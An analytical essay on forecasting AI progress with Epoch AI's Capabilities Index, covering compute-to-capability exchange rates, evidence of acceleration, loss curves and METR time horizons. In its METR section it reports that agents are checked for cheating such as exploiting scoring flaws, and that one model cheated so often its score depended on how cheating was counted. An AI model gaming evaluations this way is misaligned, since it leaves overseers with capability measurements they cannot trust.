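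The future ECI scores on the website are effective compute in different units. The project's model simulates chips, researchers and better methods, then uses the straight-line rule to convert effective compute to ECI. If the true relationship is curved, Epoch AI's actual index could differ from the forecast even if the project predicts effective compute perfectly.

The rule also needs the right value of g. Until August, the project approximated present growth by simulating a world in which only humans do AI research. As AI starts to speed up research, this underestimates how fast effective compute is growing. If the true g is 1.6 but a forecaster calibrates the rule with 1.4, each order of magnitude appears to add 10.7 points instead of 9.4. A simulation that includes AI's help, with effective compute growing at 1.6, would then raise ECI by 17 points in the first year, although the observed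 rate is 15. The project replaced the approximation because errors of this kind made its forecasts too fast.

### How many points per order of magnitude

Converting k into ECI points per order of magnitude takes two steps. Multiplying by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, gives the gain from a tenfold increase in compute instead of an e-fold one. Multiplying by 24 then converts the paper's raw units into ECI points, approximately. For the average k, the result is

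0.168 × 2.303 × 24 ≈ 9.3 points per order of magnitude

Ho and colleagues report their estimate only in raw units, so this figure is a conversion. The values for the three Llama families range from 6.6 to 11 points.

Other evidence gives rates outside that range. Ho and colleagues also fitted one line through all the models with known training compute, which gave a k of 0.22, or about 12 points. They expected this method to overestimate k because later models had better recipes as well as more compute.

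In the AI Futures Project's model, effective compute increased 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude, from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Their raw scores are 1.60 and 2.65, a gap equivalent to about 25 ECI points, or 6.3 points per order of magnitude.

Cunningham and colleagues use a much higher rate. They define capability as the exponential of ECI and estimate that a 1% increase in training compute raises it by about 6.5%, so ECI rises by about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e, or 15 points when it grows tenfold. They base the figure on the same paper and on Epoch AI's later work. At the alternative conversion rate of 29 ECI points per raw unit, the k of 0.22 from all models would give nearly the same rate.

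The table shows what each rate implies if ECI rises by 15 points a year. The last column assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and attributes the remaining growth to better recipes.

| Basis for the rate | ECI points per order of magnitude | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 15 | 10-fold | 2-fold |
| One line through all models | 12 | 17-fold | 4-fold |
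| LLaMA 2 | 11 | 23-fold | 5-fold |
| Average of the Llama families | 9.3 | 41-fold | 9-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 6.6 | 180-fold | 41-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 6.3 | 240-fold | 53-fold |

The estimates at the bottom of the table are very sensitive to small changes. If the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 24 points instead of 25, the last row would imply growth of about 300-fold a year.

The 10,000-fold figure for GPT-4 to GPT-5 also doesn't fit the present growth rate well. The two releases were 29 months apart, so it implies that effective compute grew about 45-fold a year, while ECI rose by only about 10 points a year between them. The 240-fold figure comes from applying the same ratio of ECI points to effective compute to today's faster rise in ECI. Growth in effective compute may have sped up that much, but that would require an efficiency gain larger than nearly all published estimates. It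 seems more likely that 10,000 is too high or that an order of magnitude of effective compute now adds more ECI points than it did then.

A rate of about 9 points is a reasonable working value. It implies a yearly efficiency gain close to tenfold, which is the best guess for all stages of training in Epoch AI's newsletter essay. But 15 points is also defensible, especially for someone who thinks efficiency improves only two- or threefold a year.

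### Power laws and changes of pace

Forecasters use the logarithm of effective compute because growth in AI is multiplicative. If effective compute grows 41-fold a year, every model more than a year old would sit in the first few percent of an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, each year takes up about the same space, and changing the reference date only shifts the points sideways.

The choice of axis determines what an outcome curve means. Suppose that revenue grows tenfold with every 15 ECI points and that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds p points. Then

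revenue ∝ 10^(ECI/15) ∝ (effective compute)^(p/15)

An exponential in ECI, or in log effective compute, is therefore a power law in effective compute. At 9.3 points per order of magnitude, the exponent is 0.62, so ten times the effective compute brings roughly 4.2 times the revenue. At 15 points per order of magnitude, the exponent is 1, so revenue is proportional to effective compute.

If an outcome and effective compute each grow by a constant percentage a year, eliminating the date from the two trends also gives a power law. Its exponent is the outcome's growth rate divided by that of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues prove that if a 1% increase in effective compute always changes time horizon by the same percentage, the relationship between the two must be a power law.

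Epoch AI warns that a linear ECI scale doesn't make other quantities linear in ECI. Revenue, for instance, could rise slowly until models become reliable enough to replace a service, and then rise very fast. Forecasters therefore have to check the shape of the curve separately for each outcome.

The main advantage of this axis is that a forecaster can change the pace of one cause at a time. At 9.3 points per order of magnitude, the yearly rise in ECI is

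9.3 × (log₁₀ of compute growth + log₁₀ of efficiency growth)

The table applies this formula to four hypothetical scenarios. When AI assistance "doubles the pace" of research, recipes improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two, so a 9.2-fold yearly gain becomes about 85-fold (9.2²).

| Scenario | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | ECI points a year | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
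| Recent pace continues | 4.5-fold | 9.2-fold | 15 | 10-fold |
| Compute growth slows | 2-fold | 9.2-fold | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI doubles the pace of research | 4.5-fold | 85-fold | 24 | 39-fold |
| Both | 2-fold | 85-fold | 21 | 24-fold |

A forecast that fits revenue to dates would give tenfold growth in every row. The AI Futures Project therefore argues for fitting revenue to ECI, so that the forecast can account for slower data centre construction or for AI that speeds up AI research.

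The scenarios oversimplify by treating compute and efficiency as independent. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a shortage of chips would probably slow efficiency gains too. At the opposite extreme from independence, in Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of compute would halve ECI's annual rise to 7.5 points.

A company also has to train a new model before it benefits from a better training recipe. In August, the AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model by simulating the leading company's training runs. The change somewhat slowed the progress it forecasts after AI research is automated.

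### How much of the line is true by definition

If forecasters calculate effective compute by using ECI to decide when two models are equally capable, the straight line follows partly from how they define effective compute.

Suppose two models each used 10²⁶ FLOP and the second scored 19 points higher on ECI. At 9.3 points per order of magnitude, the second model's recipe must be about 110 times as efficient, so its effective compute is about 110 times as large. Both models then lie exactly on the line, as they would with any other gap, because the calculation sets the efficiency gain to match the gap. A perfect fit between ECI and effective compute calculated this way is therefore no evidence for the theory.

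The straight line assumes that capability within a model family rises linearly with log compute, and that different recipes have the same slope. Either assumption could be wrong. If slopes differ, an efficiency gain measured in small models would give wrong predictions for large ones. The evidence on slopes is weak. The estimated slopes for LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 differ by 40%, but with only four models per family, the difference could be noise.

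A more independent test would measure efficiency without using benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues mention one such measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, effective compute on this measure grew about 11-fold a year, so 15 ECI points a year would mean about 14 points per order of magnitude, close to the rate Cunningham and colleagues use. But the measure ignores reasoning training and every other improvement after pretraining, and it concerns a very low level of performance. The true efficiency gain is probably larger, which would mean fewer points per order of magnitude.

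Whether ECI is a straight line in log effective compute also depends partly on the S-shaped curve used to model benchmark scores, which fits them no better than a clipped straight line. A different curve would stretch some parts of the capability scale relative to others, so a relationship that is straight on one scale could be slightly bent on the other.

The circular definition doesn't distort some forecasts. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, halving the growth of effective compute halves the growth of ECI whatever the value of g, because g appears in both steps and cancels out. The circularity matters when training compute and recipes change at different rates. If training compute stopped growing and recipes kept improving at the same pace, ECI would rise by 5 points a year at an exchange rate of 15 points per order of magnitude, 9 points at 9.3, and 11 points at 6.3.

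### Compute, algorithms and dates rose together

The exchange rate is hard to determine from historical data because compute and recipes both improved fairly steadily, rather than at different times, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

Adding release dates to Ho and colleagues' regression nearly halved the apparent effect of compute. The line through all models used compute alone to explain capability, and gave a k of 0.22. When the researchers also included each model's release date, the estimated efficiency gain rose to 20-fold a year, which implies a k of only about 0.12. The first estimate attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better recipes. The second is unstable because compute and release date rose together, so small quirks in the data can shift the estimated effect from one to the other. Errors in the compute estimates also tend to make the effect of compute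 look too small.

The same problem affects any outcome curve. If log effective compute rises by exactly 1.6 a year, a fit on log effective compute and a fit on the date are the same fit with different units on the axis, so their errors on past data are identical. A forecaster who prefers effective compute does so because of a theory about what causes progress, and past trends alone can't show that this theory forecasts better.

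Models that depart from the trend provide better evidence. Ho and colleagues used model families because they contain models with similar release dates and very different amounts of compute. They also made the opposite comparison, grouping models from different dates whose training compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a chosen level, and measured how fast the best capability in each group rose. The median rate was about 0.4 raw units a year, or roughly 10 ECI points. Capability clearly rises without more training compute, but the rates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, and some groups contained only three models. This range is too wide to determine k.

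Because the data constrain total growth better than its causes, mixing numbers from different analyses is risky. Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation is a useful example. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without more chips or human researchers. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort, which they set at 1 because they assume that both triple each year
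- the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point
- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e, which they set at 6.5

The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity per ECI point. They estimate that the recent figure is about 9%.

Someone who prefers the Llama-based exchange rate might replace 6.5 with 4, which would raise the threshold to 25% and make acceleration look much less likely. But an exchange rate that low also implies that efficiency is growing about ninefold a year rather than threefold, which doubles the first number. With both changes, the threshold is about 12%, which is lower than the original, so changing only the exchange rate would move it in the wrong direction.

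### Slopes that change with scale

The derivation assumes that a better recipe leaves k unchanged, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that algorithmic progress might change it. They lacked frontier models at sufficiently different scales to test this. Suppose, for example, that an old recipe gains 9 ECI points per order of magnitude of compute, a new one gains 10, and both perform equally well at 10²² FLOP.

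| Training compute with the new recipe (FLOP) | Lead over the old recipe | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0 points | None |
| 10²⁴ | 2 points | 1.7-fold |
| 10²⁶ | 4 points | 2.8-fold |
| 10²⁸ | 6 points | 4.6-fold |

The efficiency gain grows with compute, even though nobody has improved the recipe since its invention. Someone who measured the gain each year while companies scaled up their training runs would see steady algorithmic progress, but it would stop if compute stopped growing.

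*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures a real case of this kind, the Transformer's growing advantage over the older LSTM. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Successively larger Transformers show rapid efficiency gains relative to an LSTM, but could show none relative to the first Transformer.

But the same experiments support the assumption of a constant slope in many cases. When the researchers removed four later refinements from a modern Transformer, it performed worse but still improved with scale at almost the same rate. The choice between two common optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training, didn't noticeably change the slope either. The assumption seems fairly safe for small refinements to an existing design but unsafe across a change of architecture. The experiments measured the loss in small pretraining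 runs, so they provide little evidence about whether reasoning training has changed the slope of ECI.

In the Llama estimates, by contrast, k falls from 0.20 for LLaMA 2 to 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. Taken literally, this would mean that Meta's newer recipe gained less from extra compute. Four models per family are too few to establish that, but the estimates don't support the idea that slopes have generally been getting steeper.

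Cunningham and colleagues guess that the slope has been roughly constant, because capability has looked close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude of training compute. They note that this evidence concerns compute. If recipes work better at larger scales, the return to better algorithms could change even while the return to compute stays the same. They also want estimates from after 2024, since companies have published little about the training compute of recent models.

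A slight bend in the line would cause only a small error over a year or two, but the error would grow over a longer period. Suppose the next order of magnitude of effective compute adds 9.3 ECI points and each one after that adds 5% less than the one before. A straight-line forecast would be too high by half a point after two orders of magnitude and by 12 points after eight, which is about five years of growth at the recent pace. If revenue grows tenfold with every 15 points, a 12-point error would overstate revenue sixfold.

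## Has the rate of capability growth changed?

The AI Futures Project's conversion rule uses a rate of 15 ECI points a year, which describes only the recent past. In 2023 and most of 2024, the best available score rose about half as fast. Anyone projecting ECI forward has to decide which period's rate to extend and whether growth sped up again in 2026.

### Reading a change of pace off the scale

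Analysts usually plot the scores of frontier models, those that set a record when they came out, against their release dates. They fit two straight lines, let a computer choose the date that separates them, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the frontier now gains twice as many points a year as before.

A new kind of model can also raise scores in a single jump without changing how fast they grow afterward. A jump adds the same few points to every future year, while faster growth adds more each year, so the two lead to very different forecasts. They are easy to confuse when there are only a handful of models on either side of the break in the trend. If the two fitted lines have to meet, they can account for a jump only if the steeper line starts too early.

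ECI rises linearly with the log of effective compute, so if ECI really is rising faster than before, either companies are adding compute faster or their methods are improving faster. At 9.3 ECI points per order of magnitude of effective compute, a change from 6 points a year to 14 means that effective compute went from growing about 4-fold a year to 32-fold.

The 4-fold figure is hard to believe, because training compute alone was growing four- to fivefold a year, which leaves almost no room for better methods. Perhaps training compute for the record-setting models of 2023 and 2024 grew more slowly than the industry average. Or each order of magnitude of effective compute may have added fewer ECI points then. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, 6 points a year is about 5 points per order of magnitude. In that case, a new kind of model changed the number of points per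 order of magnitude, and ECI could speed up without any change in the growth of chips or the pace of research.

The index will speed up more than general capability does if Epoch AI adds benchmarks in the skills that companies are working on hardest, or if companies train their models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's latest trend analysis, which uses scores from 1 September 2026, fits separate lines to the reasoning and non-reasoning models that set records for their kind. The slope is about 14 points a year for the 13 reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, and about 6 for the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line also starts higher. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, it was at 137.3, while the non-reasoning line was at 132.6. Reasoning models therefore brought a jump of nearly 5 points,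 or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, followed by faster growth.

Ho and colleagues used an algorithm to locate a break in earlier data. It found one in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 raw units a year, a factor of 1.95. That is roughly 8 ECI points a year before the break and 17 after.

The April 2024 break is probably compatible with the idea that reasoning models caused the change, even though the first reasoning model came out five months later, in September. Epoch AI's two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, so a fit whose two pieces have to meet would tend to put the break some months before September even if nothing unusual had happened until then.

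Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, though estimates of how much vary. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024, compared with 90% for ECI. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four, which would be a 75% acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more carefully. The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its prediction error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This method favors curves that forecast well over curves that only fit past data.

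For three of the four measures (ECI, the logarithm of time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests), two separate lines fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. This result held up in a check for more frequent model releases, which can make progress look faster than it is. But for any one measure, several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it sped up once or has been accelerating all along. The difference matters for forecasts because a curve that keeps bending upwards soon rises far above a straight line.

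The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to see.

The other three measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ECI draws on METR's time horizons and on some of the same benchmarks as the mathematics index. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The 2024 speed-up is well established for those subjects, but it is much less clear how far it extended to work that is harder to check, such as legal advice or management.

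### False alarms and missed breaks

Before looking for a break in real data, Ho and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data. They simulated benchmarks that got harder at a steady rate and models that suddenly began to improve faster, generated noisy scores, and ran the whole procedure on them. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the slopes before and after the break passed a threshold.

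When noise was moderate and all models accelerated, the method detected a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the method detected an eightfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a doubling.

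In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one in ten chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and suppose the method never misses a real doubling. After an alarm, the probability should be

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38) ≈ 23%

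An alarm is a reason to look more closely, as Ho and colleagues recommend. The procedure can also miss a break. Its threshold was a ratio of 2, and the ratio for the 2024 change was 1.95, so it would not have flagged the best-documented acceleration.

### The records of autumn 2026

For nearly three months in the summer of 2026, no model beat the score of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set on 9 June. By mid-August, the frontier was 2 points below Epoch AI's trend line. GPT-6 Astra broke the record in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 broke it again on 9 November. They score 169 and 174 in the November version of the index.

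The trend line fitted before Astra's release, extended forward, reaches about 166 in September and 168 on 9 November. Astra is about 3 points above this line, and Fable 5.2 is about 6 points above it, or five months ahead. Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a frontier model on 9 November, which runs from about 164 to 174. The new scores come from the Bayesian version of the index and the trend line comes from its predecessor, a difference that could account for about a point of the gap. Bogaart and colleagues mention the idea that AI is now speeding up AI research, but caution that the score is "just one data point".

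The apparent pace depends heavily on the starting point. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose by 11.5 points in five months, or 28 points a year, but that period begins just before the summer lull. From GPT-5, in August 2025, to Fable 5.2, the rate is 19 points a year.

It may also matter which company is setting the records. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of comments begun in 2024 and still in use), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the frontier by company. The 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but they sped up in late 2025, also by about a factor of two. On this account, each company accelerated once, probably when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and led the field afterwards. The industry as a whole did not accelerate twice, to four times its 2023 rate.

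Epoch AI's scores support the part about Anthropic. Anthropic's best score rose by 12 points a year between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5. The second rate covers only eight months, and choosing a different model to divide the two periods would change both rates.

This explanation offers limited reassurance, because even if Anthropic's speed-up was a one-off, the company now leads the frontier and its recent rate is well above 14 points a year. The table projects the frontier forward from 9 November 2026 under four interpretations of the latest record.

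| Reading of Fable 5.2's score | ECI after one year | ECI after two years |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky result, and the frontier returns to the old line | 182 | 196 |
| A one-off step, followed by the old pace of 14 points a year | 188 | 202 |
| Anthropic's recent pace of 22 points a year continues | 196 | 218 |
| The industry's pace has doubled to 28 points a year | 202 | 230 |

The readings differ by 20 points after one year, and frontier models typically fall within a few points of the line. A year of new releases should therefore rule out at least one of the extremes.

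People also disagree about the cause. nostalgebraist points out that many observers credit the recent speed-up to AI agents that help write code, but nobody offered that explanation for the similar break in 2024, when such agents were much weaker. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, but accepts that some of the gain came from progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning. Davidson adds that the acceleration matters even if AI labour contributed little, because the same amount of research must then be producing more capability than before, which would also strengthen any future feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

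### Anthropic's internal index

Starting with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has reported on its internal version of ECI in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of that model's card, the internal index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. The company combines its results with Epoch AI's public dataset. To check for acceleration, it fits a line with two segments to the scores over time and calculates the ratio of their slopes.

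In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a single line to eight of its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of trend. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic judged to be within the error of the historical trend. Opus 4.7 did not enter the slope ratio calculation because it scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview and so did not advance Anthropic's frontier.

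Opus 4.7 is not as far above the line as one might expect if Mythos Preview had helped Anthropic's researchers improve all their later models faster. But this is only weak evidence against such a speedup, because the two models came out close together and Opus 4.7 may have been nearly finished before Mythos Preview could have helped much with it.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests more ordinary explanations for Mythos Preview's position. It may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have been catching up after lagging on ECI. Anthropic may also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that the model is about five times as large. At 9.3 points per order of magnitude, five times the usual compute would add 6.5 points. That is close to the observed gap if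 points on Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scales are about the same size. Such an increase brings future progress forward, and a company can't repeat it at every release.

METR later published a graph of Anthropic's internal scores that included some unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph several ways and put its recent trend at 29 points a year, about twice the 13.6 that Anthropic had measured earlier. METR rejected the idea that Mythos was only a one-off jump. dprkay found that a jump combined with a smaller change of slope, to 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the points quite well. METR could publish almost none of the underlying data, so outsiders can do little to choose between the two explanations.

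These scores do not belong on the same graph as Epoch AI's. Few results connect Anthropic's private tests to the public ones, so small errors in those links can shift or stretch the whole internal scale. Anthropic's trend line also describes its own models, while Epoch AI's describes the industry. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above Anthropic's line but about 4 points below Epoch AI's, because Anthropic was behind the frontier at the time.

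Ratios of slopes are easier to compare than the slopes themselves because they have no units. The slope of Anthropic's internal scores roughly doubled, which is consistent with the rise from 12 to 22 points a year in its public scores. But outsiders can't see which private benchmarks the company added or when, and a shift in their mix towards coding would produce the same pattern.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

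Pretraining loss does not depend on benchmarks. The record that Pachocki published in November 2026 covers OpenAI's base models, which have only been pretrained. The figures listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) include losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

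Cotra and Denain got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting a two-piece line to these data, excluding an internal OpenAI model. The line's slope changes in February 2026. Other reasonable fits give accelerations of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new pace, compared with more than three years at the old one.

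The ratio is as high as seven largely because the earlier period was so slow. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, which is about the entire fall that the first line shows between 2022 and early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. The new pace is only three to four times as fast as the average for the whole period since GPT-3.5.

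gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this history explains most of the break. OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, in about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had a backlog of methods and chips to use on larger models. On this reading, the loss is returning to where it would have been without the delay, and the fall should slow once the backlog runs out. gw offers this as the explanation to beat rather than as an established fact.

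Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, gives some evidence of an acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the levels are not comparable.

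The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the fragments a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also measures the loss on only a small sample of company code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

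### From loss to effective compute

A scaling law can convert the fall in loss into growth in effective compute, at least for pretraining. Each order of magnitude of effective compute lowers the loss by less than the last, so a loss that falls seven times as fast implies that effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, is growing more than seven times as fast.

The conversion is extremely sensitive to the floor, which nobody can observe directly. The table starts from a loss of 0.9 and uses an invented scaling exponent of 0.05.

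| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute when loss falls by 0.022 | When loss falls by 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6-fold | 45-fold |
| 0.4 | 2.5-fold | 1,800-fold |

Both rows describe the same loss data. The last column extrapolates the new pace to a full year, although it had lasted only nine months by late November. A rate of 1,800-fold a year is far beyond any published estimate of compute growth and efficiency gains combined. If the floor is high enough to imply that rate, a one-time release of delayed improvements is a much more natural explanation than a new steady rate. With a floor near zero, the recent growth would be fast but not unprecedented.

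### Why ECI shows a smaller change

ECI growth has not sped up by anything close to a factor of seven. Techkoll reports that METR sees no break in early 2026, either in ECI or in the METR Capability Index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the latter index to track skills relevant to AI research. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 14 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026), then by roughly 21 points a year from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The second rate is about 1.5 times the first, but it is based on only two models, which is too few to distinguish the increase from noise.

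ECI growth should not be expected to change sevenfold, because falling loss is only one source of ECI gains. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, ECI rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the version of GPT-3.5, while the loss fell by 0.08. If that ratio still held, a fall of 0.156 a year would add 16 to 25 points a year. Reasoning training and other improvements were already adding about 14 points a year while the loss barely changed. The total would be 30 to 39 points a year, or two to three times the earlier pace. This is a crude estimate from a single pair of old models, but it suggests that the gap to explain is the one between a 1.5-fold change and a two- to threefold change.

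METR researchers proposed an explanation for the gap in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning before the answer. A model that gets better at this can gain on benchmarks while its base model's loss stays the same. ECI captures these gains because models can write as much as they need when tested. If OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of output and its progress in 2026 came more from pretraining, the loss curve would bend sharply while ECI kept climbing at about the same rate. Kaplan says large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly raised ECI but barely changed the loss, which matches the first half of this pattern.

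Models with published weights allow a direct estimate of how much each source contributes. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their ECI rose 52% as fast as that of the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), and the choice of text for measuring perplexity made little difference. About half of the progress in these models therefore came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models such as OpenAI's. If it does, freezing pretraining loss would cut the growth of frontier ECI from 14 points a year to about 7, slightly faster than it grew before reasoning models.

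## Time horizon as a function of capability

Readers can't tell from a projected rise of 14 ECI points a year what AI will be able to do. Time horizon expresses capability in hours of skilled human work, and so far its logarithm has risen roughly linearly with ECI.

### How METR measures it

To measure how long each task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

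As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. It can be written as

chance of success = σ(s × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for the task, s is the steepness of the curve, and h is the task length at which the chance is 50%. That length is the model's 50% time horizon.

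A hypothetical model with a horizon of four hours and a steepness of 0.6 has a σ(1.2), or 77%, chance of success on a one-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon. For a 16-hour task, the chance is 23%. It reaches 80% for tasks of about 48 minutes, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how hard a task is and gives little information about how long the AI works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance can differ widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

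This equation has the same form as the ECI formula, with log horizon as the capability and log human time as the difficulty. If each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same number of ECI points, log horizon must be linear in ECI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested a similar assumption on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems by letting difficulty follow a flexible curve. Difficulty rose almost linearly with log human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

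### Whether the tasks are still long enough

METR has struggled to keep its tasks difficult enough for the newest models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The new set changed some results considerably, raising GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowering that of the March 2023 GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes.

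Within a month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

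In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated so often that its result depended on how METR scored the cheating. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

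In November, METR released an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Drawing on press coverage of the update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's tasks are therefore long enough to measure a frontier model again, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR (2026) relied on other evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the ECI record holder Fable 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task about speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic.

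Errors in the human times affect the estimated doubling time of time horizons less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace.

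ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias in the growth rate. If stronger professionals did the harder tasks, the times recorded for long tasks would be shorter than a typical expert would need, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

### The line from capability to horizon

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting log time horizon from capability, using about 60% of the models with METR results, and tested it on the rest. The line had an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the typical single benchmark and 0.75 for GPQA. Some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, had a negative R², meaning they predicted worse than a constant would have.

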